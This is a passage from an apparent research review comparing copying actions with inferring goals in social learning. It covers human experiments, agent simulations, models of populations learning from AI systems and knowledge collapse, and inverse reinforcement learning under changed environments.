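Participants differed widely. About 40% never looked at the dots when they had the option, while 10% looked on most trials. About 40% of participants never went against the majority, and about 5% did so more often than not.

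Morgan and colleagues suggest that these contrary people benefit the population by preserving alternatives that become useful after a change. A rough calculation, not from their paper, only partly supports this. When participants saw one person's choice, they chose the opposite colour 14% of the time. Suppose a third of the population learns individually and is right 95% of the time, and everyone else copies one random person, either every time or with a 14% chance of choosing the opposite.

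| Social learners who are right | Without contrary choices | With 14% contrary choices |
|---|---|---|
| Just after a switch | 7% | 29% |
| One generation later | 36% | 51% |
| Just before the next switch | 93% | 71% |
| Average over ten generations | 69% | 63% |

The right-hand column is very close to the observed accuracy at all three points. Contrary choices raise accuracy for the first three generations after a switch and lower it for the remaining seven, so they lower it on average. If the world switched every five generations, they would raise it slightly, from 54% to 56%. They would be less useful in a world with more than two states, where someone who goes against the majority is unlikely to pick the one right answer.

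Morgan and colleagues conclude that human social learning is a compromise between flexibility and fidelity. People mostly follow the majority, which helps preserve good information in stable periods. But it also means they don't adjust enough to avoid a severe loss when the environment changes. The results therefore give only limited support to the idea that culture evolved as an adaptation to instability. The participants were also present-day Americans making choices about dots, so the experiment cannot show which habits evolution favoured in the distant past.

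The researchers acknowledge that their simulations left out two important advantages of culture, because participants could not copy the most successful people or improve on what they learned. In the fishing experiment, good performers' messages were more likely to survive. In the dots experiment, good performers had more offspring but no more influence on what others saw, so wrong choices were just as visible as right ones. This probably understates how well people cope with change when they can see who is doing well.

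Participants in the dots task also had no way to pass on a goal. They could show others that they had chosen blue, but not explain that the aim was to match the more common colour. The fishing experiment allowed such explanations, but each participant received only one message, so there was no majority to follow. A culture might pass on useful goals and still respond slowly to change if its members trusted the most common advice too much.

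### Switching between copying choices and inferring goals

In *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning* (a 2019 preprint, published in final form in 2020), Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty studied how a person switches between action copying and goal copying. Participants played a game with three slot machines, each of which displayed its chances of giving a green, blue or red token. Only one colour was valuable at any time, and participants didn't know which.

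On two thirds of trials, participants watched a partner who, unlike them, knew the valuable colour. On the rest, they played for themselves. One machine was out of use on each trial, and which one varied. The machine the partner had just used might no longer be the best one available, so the researchers could distinguish people who repeated the partner's choice from people who worked out which colour the partner wanted.

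Thirty people played the game in a brain scanner, and another 30 took part in a replication. The valuable colour changed either once or five times in each block of 30 trials. The machines also varied in how predictable they were, giving their most likely token either 75% or 50% of the time.

The researchers estimated how much each participant relied on inferring the goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.60 when the valuable colour changed often and the machines were predictable, and 0.47 when the colour changed rarely and the machines were less predictable. In the replication, the figures were 0.55 and 0.43. People shifted in the expected direction, but they used a mixture of copying and inferring the goal in both conditions.

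The brain signals the researchers had linked to copying did not replicate, so they revised their account of copying. In the new version, people infer the goal when they can do so reliably, and otherwise tend to repeat the partner's latest choice. This version predicted choices as well as the original in the first group and slightly better in the second. These results are less certain than those of the planned analyses because the researchers devised the new version after seeing the data.

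Goal copying could work here even though the valuable outcome kept changing, because the partner always knew the current goal, as the mentor did in the boat simulations. Participants could also see how to reach any goal, because each machine displayed its chances of producing each outcome. In the fishing experiment, by contrast, the goal stayed the same and people had to find out which bait worked.

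In the boat game, Levy and colleagues used a sequence of choices designed to mislead anyone who simply copied. The mentor first chose a boat with only a 20% chance of catching the valuable fish, because the better boat was not available. The mentor took the better boat when it was available on the next trial, then returned to the poor one when the better boat was missing again. A participant who could then choose either boat would take the poor one if copying and the better one if inferring the goal. On average, people made the choice that fitted the goal 62% of the time. As in the slot-machine game, the best explanation was a mixture of inferring the goal and repeating the last choice. Levy and colleagues suggest that people may fall back on repetition when their attention lapses or they can't make sense of what the mentor is doing.

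## Copying an action versus learning a belief when perception is limited

In the boat and slot-machine games, participants watched someone who knew more than they did. Outside the laboratory, people often learn from others who overlook the same things they do. Individuals who perceive little need help because they learn slowly alone, but others who perceive just as little can offer less help. In *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, Taylor-Davies (2026) simulated populations of foragers to see how these two effects balance.

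### Learning which mushrooms are safe

The foragers meet mushrooms with two to six features, each with two possible values. A hidden rule determines which mushrooms are edible. With three features, say cap colour, spots and size, the rule might be that a mushroom is edible if it is red and small, with or without spots. Taylor-Davies writes such a rule as [+1 0 −1], where the zero means the second feature doesn't matter. Only two of the eight possible species are edible under this rule, but the simulation shows edible and poisonous mushrooms equally often.

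In each trial, every agent meets the same mushroom and either eats or discards it. Eating an edible mushroom earns 1 point, eating a poisonous one loses 1, and discarding earns nothing. Agents start with 5 points, can hold at most 10, lose 0.01 per trial, and die if they fall below zero. A newborn therefore dies after five poisonous meals in a row, or after about 500 trials if it discards everything.

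An individual learner assigns a probability to every possible rule, of which there are 27 with three features and 729 with six. Before each choice, it picks one rule at random, favouring the more probable ones, and acts as if that rule were true. If it eats the mushroom, it finds out whether the mushroom was edible and lowers the probability of every rule that predicted the wrong result. It learns nothing from mushrooms it discards.

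For each mushroom, agents notice only a random subset of the features, and they ignore any part of a rule that concerns a feature they missed. Suppose an agent correctly believes that small red mushrooms are edible, but notices only the red cap of a large one. The red cap fits the rule, so the agent eats the mushroom and loses a point. It then lowers the probability it assigns to the true rule, because that rule, applied to the cap alone, predicted that the mushroom was edible.

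Taylor-Davies compared two kinds of social learner. An action copier picks another agent at random and does whatever that agent does, without making its own judgement or learning from the result. A belief learner picks another agent at random and finds out whether that agent thinks the mushroom is edible. It lowers the probability of every rule that disagrees with this opinion, just as if it had found out by eating the mushroom, and then makes its own choice. It can therefore learn about a mushroom without eating it.

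### Why moderate perception favours social learning

The first experiment added two newcomers to a population of 100 individual learners that had already learned for 500 trials. Only one newcomer used social information. Taylor-Davies compared how long they survived over the next 1,000 trials, running 500 simulations for each combination of perception and number of features.

Both kinds of social learning helped most when perception was moderate. All the newcomers did about equally badly when agents noticed almost nothing, and the social learner's advantage shrank as agents came close to noticing everything.

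Demonstrators with poor perception have little to teach because they often choose wrongly even when they know the rule. Suppose an agent knows for certain that small red mushrooms are the edible ones. A calculation from the rules of the game gives it a 66% chance of choosing correctly if it notices each feature a quarter of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The chance rises to 91% if it notices each feature three quarters of the time. But a newcomer that perceives this well can also work out the rule quickly from its own meals, so it has less to gain from others.

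The second experiment let the mix of learners evolve. It began with 200 individual learners, and social learners appeared by mutation. To remove the effects of mutation and chance, Taylor-Davies compared the share of social learners after 10,000 trials with their share in simulations where the "social" type behaved exactly like the individual type. Selection for social learning was again strongest at moderate perception, and it was stronger when mushrooms had more features.

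Taylor-Davies points to a similar result in a 2011 model of teaching by Fogarty, Strimling and Laland. In that model, evolution didn't favour teaching a skill if it was very easy, because learners could pick it up in other ways, or if it was very hard, because few teachers had it.

The simulations suggest that the species most dependent on social learning should have moderate abilities relative to the demands of their environment. Humans look like an exception, since they have unusually strong abilities and still learn most of what they know from others. Taylor-Davies answers that people keep making their own world more complex, so their abilities remain moderate relative to its demands. That may be right, but this explanation makes the prediction hard to test unless researchers can measure ability and complexity separately from how much a species copies.

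### A mistake that lasts and a mistake that doesn't

When there were only two or three features, belief learners that noticed less than about half of the features died sooner than newcomers that ignored everyone else. Action copiers never did worse than individual learners in the first experiment. Taylor-Davies explains that a wrong opinion distorts a belief learner's later choices, while a wrongly copied action affects only one trial.

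This can happen even when everyone else already knows the truth, as with the rule about small red mushrooms. Suppose agents notice each feature 30% of the time. When a large red mushroom appears, 70% of them miss its size and think it is edible. A newcomer that does notice the size has a 70% chance of hearing an opinion that counts against the true rule and in favour of a simpler one, that all red mushrooms are edible. Its own meals never favour the simpler rule in this way, because large red mushrooms are always poisonous.

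An action copier among the same agents would eat the large red mushroom 70% of the time and lose a point each time. But its next choice would depend only on the next agent it copied.

In the first experiment, the harm to belief learners disappeared with four or more features, because agents with poor perception found it so hard to learn the rule alone that bad advice made little difference. The harm also depends on how much belief learners trust others, since they give another agent's guess as much weight as the result of a meal. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* that learners in many other models give less weight to unreliable sources. Belief learners that did so would presumably suffer less.

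Action copiers have a different weakness when they become common. In the second experiment, selection worked slightly against them under some conditions, and Taylor-Davies attributes this to an effect like the one in Rogers' model, where copiers do worse as their share grows. Even though the hidden rule never changes, someone has to look at each new mushroom and judge it, and action copiers leave that to others.

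*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) describes a related problem among people who decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each has a private clue and can see what earlier people chose, but not their clues. If the first two people adopt, the third does best to follow them whatever her own clue suggests. Her choice then adds nothing to what later people know, so they all adopt too.

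Belief learners still look at each mushroom and form an opinion, so they keep supplying information to others, but that opinion isn't fully independent because it may include mistakes they picked up from someone else. In the second experiment, belief learning was harmful under a wider range of conditions than in the first, and selection against it was stronger than against action copying. Taylor-Davies thinks this is because belief learners were harmed both by the mistakes in the beliefs they picked up and by the effects of becoming more common.

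### From copying the fittest to copying the majority

In the first two experiments, social learners chose whom to learn from at random. The third experiment, in which mushrooms had four features, added learners that followed the fittest agent (the one with the most points) and learners that followed the majority. Following the fittest worked better when perception was poor, and following the majority worked better when perception was good. This happened with both actions and beliefs, but the contrast was stronger with actions.

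Taylor-Davies explains that when perception is poor, a few agents have a lucky run of meals and end up knowing much more than the rest, and their high scores make them easy to find. When perception is good, most agents know about the same amount, and following the majority protects a learner from any one agent's mistake.

At low perception, even picking someone at random gave a learner better information than following the majority. This contradicts an earlier prediction that majority copying should always beat random copying. The table below, calculated from the rules of the game, suggests why. The calculation assumes that a large population already knows that small red mushrooms are the edible ones, and that each agent misses features independently.

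| Chance of noticing each feature | A random agent is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 63% | 50% |
| 40% | 74% | 67% |
| 60% | 84% | about 100% |
| 80% | 93% | about 100% |

Copying the majority isn't guaranteed to beat copying a random agent, even though a random agent is right more than half the time in every row. This is because agents vote on one mushroom at a time. If they notice each feature 40% of the time, 60% of them miss the size of a large red mushroom, so the majority always eats it. Someone who copied a random agent would avoid it 40% of the time.

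In this example, the fittest agent would do no better than a random one because everyone knows the same rule. In the simulations, copying the fittest had an advantage because agents differed in what they knew and learners could identify the fittest agent without error. Real learners have to judge success from signs that may be late or misleading, and finding out what the majority thinks can take time.

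The last experiment let perception evolve too, starting from an average of 0.2 perceived features out of four. As perception steadily improved, learners that copied the fittest spread first, and those that copied the majority later overtook them. Better perception carried no penalty in the simulation. If it required a larger brain that used more energy, perception might stop improving before the majority copiers overtook the others.

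Individual learners disappeared almost immediately from populations with belief learners, but declined slowly in populations with action copiers. Taylor-Davies suggests that action copiers needed individual learners more because the copiers contributed no information of their own.

### When the rule changes or a copier pays attention

The rule stays the same throughout each simulation, so the results don't show which kind of learner copes better with change. There is always something to learn because newborns know nothing. If the rule did change, a belief learner would have to unlearn its old beliefs while hearing the same outdated beliefs from others. An action copier would have nothing to unlearn and would improve as soon as the agents around it did. Changing the rule partway through a run would test this prediction, which is based on how the two types work.

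The contrast between the two types is also starker than it needs to be, because Taylor-Davies's action copiers never learn from what they eat. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, agents that followed an expert around a grid also learned from where they went. Those that built an internal map ended up with maps more like the expert's than agents that had explored alone did, especially near the rewards. Following the expert gave them similar experiences to learn from, without any attempt to infer what the expert believed.

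Uchiyama, Tennie and Wu, in *Model-Based Assimilation Transmits and Recombines World Models*, propose that people learn beliefs this way too, because imitation changes what a person experiences and the person then learns from that experience as usual. If they are right, people can acquire beliefs by copying actions, without the effort of working out what someone else thinks. The simulations show that this is possible, but neither work tests it on people.

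### Learning a belief without inferring a goal

Belief learning and the goal copying described earlier both involve more than repeating an action, but a belief about mushrooms is about the world, whereas a goal is about what somebody wants. Inferring goals would be useless in the mushroom game because every agent has the same goal, to eat edible mushrooms and avoid poisonous ones. The difficulty is telling the two kinds apart. In the boat game, by contrast, the unknown was which fish the mentor wanted.

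Outside such games, a learner often has to work out both. Uchiyama and colleagues distinguish inferring what a person finds valuable from inferring the beliefs and desires behind it. Someone who drives to a supermarket across town may like it better, or may believe that the nearer one is closed. An observer learns something about which shop is better only in the first case.

Taylor-Davies's belief learners avoid this difficulty because they can read another agent's opinion without effort or error. Taylor-Davies expects that if social learning were more demanding, the overall pattern would hold, but social learning would be less useful when perception is low.

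Ying and colleagues studied the harder case in four experiments with 321 participants. Players had to reach a treasure chest, and sometimes needed an amulet from one of several wizards to pass a barrier. Only one wizard of each colour had the amulet. Players could search for it or watch another character, who might be heading for a different chest. A character that walked past a wizard might know that the wizard had no amulet, or might not need one. Watching for one step used 1 point, moving one step used 3, and asking a wizard used 5.

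The researchers compared players with a model that infers a character's goal and beliefs together, then decides whether further watching is worth the points. The model's predictions of how long people watched scored 0.89, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Versions that left out the inference, the weighing of points or both scored no higher than 0.21. People watched somewhat more than the full model predicted, perhaps out of curiosity or caution.

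In one experiment, people sometimes chose to watch a novice instead of an expert that knew where the amulet was. The novice had to ask the wizards one by one. When there were few wizards and the novice was close to one, people watched the novice, because its next move after the visit would show whether it had found the amulet. When there were many wizards, ruling one out was less helpful, and people watched the expert.

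## Populations that learn from an AI system

People can now also learn from AI systems, which take little effort to consult and are trained on the writing of millions of people, far more than anyone could watch. In *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025) added such a system to Rogers' model to see whether it would improve a population's understanding of a changing world.

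### An AI system that knows what the average person knows

The simulated population has 1,000 people. Only one behaviour is right at any time, and in each time step the world has a 1% chance of changing, which leaves everyone with the wrong behaviour. People with the right behaviour survive the step with probability 0.93, and the others with probability 0.85. Newcomers replace the dead and usually inherit a survivor's way of learning.

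People can learn in three ways:

- **Individual learning** succeeds 66% of the time, and its cost lowers this to an effective 62.7%.
- **Copying a random person** is free and works as in Rogers' model.
- **Asking the AI system** is free too. The chance of getting the right behaviour equals the share of the population that had it at the end of the last step.

The AI system updates after every step to match the population, and collects no information of its own.

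A population of individual learners scored about 0.58, which is 62.7% multiplied by the survival rate of 0.93. The score was still 0.58 with the AI system available, even when Collins and colleagues gave copying other people a higher penalty or lower reliability than asking the AI system.

This AI system has learned from everyone, but it is no more accurate than a person chosen at random. If 60% of people are right, both are right 60% of the time.

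The score combines understanding with the penalty for individual learning, which enters as a lower chance of success. In Rogers' model, which treats the two separately, average payoff stays the same while fewer people are right. The paper's formulas are also a problem, because they give a copier only 0.92 times the population's average score. That is always less than an individual learner gets, so copying should never spread. Therefore, only the simulations provide evidence that the average stays the same when copiers are present.

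### Who still finds things out

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) derives a similar result from a model closer to Rogers' own. The model contains many facts, each with some chance of changing between releases of the AI system. People who find out a fact for themselves are always right but give up an amount κ to do so. People who ask the AI system give up nothing and are right as often as the system is. Everyone then writes down what they believe, and the next release learns from what they wrote.

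Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, κ is 0.3, and 5% of facts change between releases. Before there is an AI system, everyone finds things out for themselves and earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The first release is right 95% of the time, so people who ask it earn 0.95 on average, and others start asking it too.

But people who write down what the AI system told them add nothing new. The next release learns the same answer, which is now one release older. As fewer people find things out for themselves, these repeats make up more of the training data. The table, calculated from Le's formula, shows where the system settles if the share of people who find things out for themselves stays fixed.

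| People who find things out | Average age of the AI system's information | AI system is right | People who are right | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 release | 95% | 100% | 0.70 |
| 50% | 2 releases | 90% | 95% | 0.80 |
| 25% | 4 releases | 83% | 87% | 0.79 |
| 12% | 8 releases | 70% | 74% | 0.70 |
| 5% | 20 releases | 49% | 51% | 0.50 |

People keep switching to the AI system as long as asking it earns more than 0.7, so the population ends up in the 12% row. The AI system is then right 70% of the time, or 1 − κ, and the average payoff returns to its starting value, although a quarter of people are now wrong. As in Rogers' model, the average would be higher with less copying, but that mix wouldn't last.

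The AI system may also write some of its own training data. If it writes half, about 25% of people have to find things out for themselves to keep it as accurate. An AI system that gives the majority answer in its data adapts to change more slowly, just as people who copy the majority do. In Le's simulations, fresh information had to make up 32% of the training data with such a system, instead of 12%, and the average payoff was still 0.7.

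The result is less bleak if κ differs from person to person. When Le spread it evenly between 0 and 0.6, with the AI system writing 30% of the data, the average payoff rose from 0.70 to 0.84. People who could learn easily kept doing so and gained nothing, while people who found learning hard gained a lot. Real people surely differ in this way, so these models don't justify concluding that nobody benefits.

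Le also trained small language models on invented facts about where 2,000 fictional people live. Each generation's training text was partly current and partly written by the previous model. With 30% current text and 40% of the facts changing every generation, models that built on their predecessors' training named an outdated city for 21% of people. Models trained only on current text did so for at most 3%. Outdated copied facts can therefore build up in actual language models, though these models were tiny, the facts changed very fast, and the experiment involved no real users.

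### Which remedies helped

Collins and colleagues first made the AI system unavailable whenever people could expect to do better by learning individually. People relied on it much less, but the population's score didn't change. This is probably because learning from the AI system and learning individually are about equally good at equilibrium, so there is little to gain from picking the better one.

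Letting people override the AI system makes them critical social learners, who learn individually only if the system's answer fails. This raised the population's understanding at all three rates of change tested (1%, 10% and 50% per step), though by less when the world changed very fast.

In Le's model, checking answers takes 0.05 off the checker's payoff but raises the average payoff from 0.70 to 0.93. The checkers' writing is correct, so the next release also improves. Checking spreads only if the deduction is less than κ(1 − κ), which is 0.21 here. As in the earlier models of critical learners, checking works only when people can see that an answer has failed.

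Collins and colleagues found that updating the AI system more often helped up to a point, then brought almost no further gain. A developer past that point could save money by updating less often. Updating too rarely did harm, especially in a fast-changing world.

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, reach a different conclusion about speed. In their model, an AI system that pools people's beliefs can reliably improve learning across a broad range of environments only if it updates slowly enough. The results may differ because people in Collins and colleagues' test of updating could override wrong answers, which kept many of the AI system's mistakes out of what it learned next. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues also found that systems trained on local or topic-specific data improved learning in every environment they considered. Replacing these systems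 with one global system made learning worse in at least one respect.

Collins and colleagues also modelled the case where relying on AI weakens people's ability to learn on their own. Each use cut a person's chance of success at individual learning by a tenth, so seven uses cut it by more than half. Understanding then fell below the level that critical learners otherwise reached. But when people could also copy one another, with a larger penalty but no loss of skill, they gradually used the AI system less and understanding stayed high.

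### What an orchestrator has to know

In *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) used a program called an orchestrator to decide how each simulated person should learn at each step. The 1,000 people could learn individually, copy one of their ten nearest neighbours or ask one of three AI systems. One system reflected people who had learned individually, another reflected people who had copied, and the third reflected everyone. One of the three was always unavailable.

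The population scored 0.578 without the orchestrator and 0.926 with it, almost the maximum of 0.93 that the survival rate allows. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that orchestration resolves Rogers' paradox.

For this to work, the orchestrator needs the probability that each available source is right in the current state of the world. Getting it requires checking afterwards whether each person and each AI system was right. In Bhatt and colleagues' framework, each task also comes with a label for its type, and here the types are states of the world. The orchestrator therefore seems to have information about when the world has changed, which Rogers' copiers lack.

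If everyone learns individually once, the chance that all ten of a person's neighbours fail is about 1 in 20,000, so an orchestrator that knew who had succeeded could correct nearly everyone in the next step. Collins and colleagues' rule for choosing beforehand used much less information. It compared the AI system's average accuracy with that of individual learning and couldn't identify who was right.

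The simulated world also rarely changes. The chance of a change is 0.0001 per step, so about two in three runs of 4,000 steps would contain none. Collins and colleagues used a rate a hundred times higher. In a world that stays the same, copying can raise the average even without an orchestrator. The baseline is unclear too, because Bhatt and colleagues describe it as a random choice among sources in their main text and as individual learning alone in an appendix. A convincing test would need a world that changes often and an orchestrator that has to detect the changes itself.

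They also tested orchestration on 80 people answering maths questions, in four groups of 20. People working alone got 59% right, and people who could hand questions to an AI system or another person got 58%. Those who also received suggestions about when to do so got 61%. Accuracy was 65% when people who got a question wrong on their own also had to hand over the next one on that topic. With standard errors of three or four points, even the largest gap could be due to chance. The answers never changed and the AI system learned nothing from the participants, so the study is about how well people choose helpers and doesn't test Rogers' paradox.

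### Could knowledge run out?

In Le's model the decline stops by itself, because people go back to finding things out for themselves when the AI system becomes less accurate. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes conditions in which this doesn't happen.

In this model, a good decision takes both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is useless without the general knowledge. People who study their own case also add a little to the general knowledge everyone shares. An AI system that gives good advice on particular cases leads people to study less, so they add less. General knowledge also goes out of date, and people have less reason to study as it shrinks.

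Whether this ends in collapse depends on how strongly effort responds to reward. The critical value is an elasticity of 4, at which a 1% fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by about 4%. Suppose little general knowledge is left and it then halves. Maintaining the remaining half takes a quarter of the effort needed before. If the elasticity is 2, people still put in half their earlier effort, and knowledge recovers. If it is 6, they put in only an eighth, and knowledge dwindles to nothing.

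Above an elasticity of 4, a sufficiently accurate AI system makes collapse inevitable. With a less accurate one, whether collapse happens depends on how much general knowledge there is at the start. Below 4, better AI advice reduces general knowledge without setting off a collapse. In both cases, improving accuracy beyond a certain point makes people worse off in the long run. Better sharing of what people find out always helps.

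Critics question how much can be concluded from the result. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) treats collapse as a theoretical possibility and points out that it requires people to cut their effort sharply. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects to the model's assumptions that people in each generation are identical and that generations don't overlap, and argues that adding older people would change the conclusions about stability.

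The disagreement with Le's model is about what people do when shared knowledge gets worse. If they can still work out what they need without it, worse AI answers give them a reason to do so. If their own efforts depend on the same shared knowledge, they may give up. For example, a programmer can test whether a command still works without knowing much theory, but a doctor who doesn't understand a disease may learn little from seeing one more patient.

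### What people have done so far

There is much less data on real use than there is theory. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues of activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Activity fell, and the evidence strongly suggests that people were asking AI systems instead. A 2025 study of Wikipedia by Lyu and colleagues similarly found that people read and wrote less in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

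*Doom Researching* (2026) describes a study of GPT usage data that found sudden, lasting drops in diversity after new releases, but diversity rose in some periods.

On the other side, Acemoglu and colleagues note that AI has helped scientists design new proteins and helped customer service workers by giving them relevant background information. The protein work is the more important counterexample because it added knowledge that people didn't already have.

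Posts, page views and diversity are only indirect signs of whether the supply of new knowledge is shrinking. Fewer public posts don't necessarily mean that people are finding out less, since some of the missing questions may already have had good answers, and a programmer who solves a new problem with an AI system's help has still learned something. But others can't copy her solution if she doesn't publish it.

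### When the AI system runs experiments

Real AI systems aren't limited to what people have written. Collins and colleagues mention systems that learn by playing against themselves, checking code against a compiler or acting in the physical world. These are forms of individual learning. (They also mention searching the web, but that is mostly learning from others.)

When the simulated AI system could learn individually, the population's understanding improved substantially if this learning took few resources and usually succeeded. If it often led to wrong conclusions, understanding got worse, especially when the system learned this way often because it took few resources. People who checked the system's answers were better protected from its errors.

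Le's model can be used to calculate how much experimenting would be enough, although this calculation isn't in the paper. In the example with κ at 0.3, people gain nothing in the long run if the AI system correctly re-establishes fewer than 12% of its facts by experiment before each release. It becomes more accurate at first, so more people ask it and fewer find things out for themselves, until it is right 70% of the time again. Above 12%, no person needs to find anything out, and further experiments raise the AI system's accuracy. It is right 83% of the time if it re-establishes a quarter of its facts, and 90% if it re-establishes half.

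This ignores the time and resources that experiments take, and assumes that the AI system can test whatever people need to know. It can run a program and see within seconds whether it works. But finding out whether people who eat untreated maize fall ill requires following their health for months. Without such data, an AI system still has to copy its answers to questions like that, even if it runs many experiments on other things.

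## When an AI system should copy a procedure or infer its goal

An AI system that can't run its own experiments has to learn from what people do. Imitation learning copies their actions, and inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward that explains them. The difference matters most when conditions have changed since the demonstrations.

### Why a reward might outlast a list of actions

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces the case for inferring rewards, that a reward is the shortest and most transferable description of a task, to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Russell reasoned that even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) unusable, but the reward stays the same. A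 delivery robot that has learned to turn left at the third door is stuck when someone blocks the corridor. If it has learned that parcels belong in the post room, it can look for another way there.

A copied policy also gives no guidance in situations the demonstrator never met. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) models a copier that acts at random in such situations, and shows that its behaviour in a new environment can be meaningless. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reported an early success with inferring the goal instead. Their method learned rewards that remained useful after large changes in an environment's dynamics (which actions lead to which results).

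Demonstrations from one environment usually fit several possible rewards. If the post room is next to the lift, a robot that watches people carry parcels there can't tell whether parcels belong in the post room or beside the lift. A wrong guess does no harm until the robot moves to a building where the two are far apart.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for many common models of behaviour, a reward learned under one set of dynamics is not guaranteed to work under another, even a very similar one. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* finds extra conditions that do allow transfer. One expert can be enough for small changes in dynamics. For arbitrary changes, the learner needs at least two experts who want the same thing but work under sufficiently different dynamics.

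### What happens after the environment changes

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in small, randomly generated environments with 20 situations and five actions. Ten training environments shared the same reward but had different dynamics. Each learner saw 100 demonstrations by a simulated expert and was then tested in 1,000 new environments. The table shows the learner's largest shortfall from the expert's performance in any of those 1,000, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs, so lower is better.

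| What the learner does | Training environments differ evenly | Training environments differ unevenly |
|---|---|---|
| Copies actions from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Infers a reward from one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Learns one robust policy by imitation across several environments | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| Infers a reward from all ten environments in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Infers a reward from environments it chooses for their information | 2.9 | 12.6 |

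With demonstrations from a single environment, copying actions did better than inferring a reward. When the environments differed evenly, varied demonstrations helped both approaches, and robust imitation came close to the best result. When they differed unevenly, inferring a reward from all ten environments in turn was barely better than copying actions from one, and the clear advantage came from choosing which demonstrations to ask for.

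A second test used 100 mazes with three possible goals. A learner that chose its own mazes needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as one that saw 100 in a fixed rotation. The first learner often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. The expert wandered at random in those mazes, which showed that all the squares it could reach were worth the same. Records of people's ordinary work probably contain few cases as informative as these.

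The comparison uses tiny environments, and it favours inferring rewards because the learner could plan with full knowledge of each new environment's dynamics and knew how closely the expert's behaviour followed the reward. Villin and colleagues show that a wrong assumption about the expert adds an error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the best behaviour.

Errors in an inferred reward carry over into the new plan. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) studied this in a simulator of treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with 128 patient states and eight combinations of treatments. The task was to infer a reward from 2,500 expert treatment episodes and use it to plan for patients who responded differently, with 25,000 episodes of ordinary data about them. One method inferred the reward and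 then planned, while another solved both problems together so that errors in the reward had less effect on the plan.

Solving them together cut the error in the estimated value of patients' states by 92%. But the shortfall in treatment quality fell only from 0.171 to 0.168, because a better estimate helps only when it changes a decision. Hao and colleagues don't compare their method with copying the expert in their main results, so the experiment doesn't show which approach a hospital should prefer.

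### Behaviour that fits any goal

Watching people in more environments can show whether their goal is the post room or the lift. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a deeper problem that this can't solve. People don't always act in their own interests, so anyone inferring what they want also has to assume something about how they plan.

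Suppose a technician always labels blood tubes before processing them. She may want labelled tubes and act sensibly, hate labelled tubes and always do the opposite of what she wants, or have no preferences and act from habit. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward fits any behaviour if the learner can choose a suitable account of how the person plans.

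Their main argument is that choosing the simplest explanation of the technician's behaviour favours absurd accounts of what she wants over the right one, and barely distinguishes the right one from its opposite. A computer program that already describes her behaviour needs only a few more lines to add "and she wants whatever she does" or "and she wants nothing". A realistic account of her aims, biases and lapses of memory needs many more. Reversing that account, so that she wants the opposite and plans to defeat her own wishes, adds almost nothing to its length.

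A system that misjudges how people plan can misjudge what they want in ordinary cases too. A common method assumes that people are noisily rational, choosing each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If a technician skips a safety check on 90% of busy days, a system using this method will infer that she values skipping more than checking, by ln 9, or about 2.2 units. If she actually forgets the check when she is busy, that inference is wrong, and watching her for longer will only make the system more confident in it.

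Travel data raise the same difficulty. Drivers may avoid a road because they dislike it or because it is usually congested. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on route choice, warns that a learned reward transfers only if it captures a stable preference rather than local opportunities, congestion or sensor faults.

An AI system may still be able to infer goals despite the proof. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so they must share assumptions that behaviour alone can't supply. An AI system could be given such assumptions or learn them from what people write about one another. It could also ask the technician why she skips the check. But its chance of inferring the wrong goal depends on how good its assumptions are, and more observation won't necessarily reduce that chance.

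### A rule that allows for wrong goals

In Roberts-Gaal and Cushman's model, copying an action is better when the expected loss from shocks is smaller than λ, the cost of inferring the goal. The rule below extends that comparison to wrong goals and harmful procedures. It is a new calculation and does not come from any of the papers.

Let V now be the value of success. After a relevant change, which has probability Δ, a copied procedure loses M on average. A system that infers the goal gets it wrong with probability ε, and pursuing the wrong goal loses L. If it gets the goal right, it finds a way to achieve it. The expected payoffs are

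copying: (1 − Δ)V − ΔM = V − Δ(V + M)

inferring the goal: (1 − ε)V − εL − λ = V − ε(V + L) − λ.

Copying the procedure is therefore better when

Δ(V + M) < ε(V + L) + λ.

The left side is the expected loss from outdated procedures, and the right side is the expected loss from wrong goals plus the cost of inference. When ε and M are both zero, this is the original rule.

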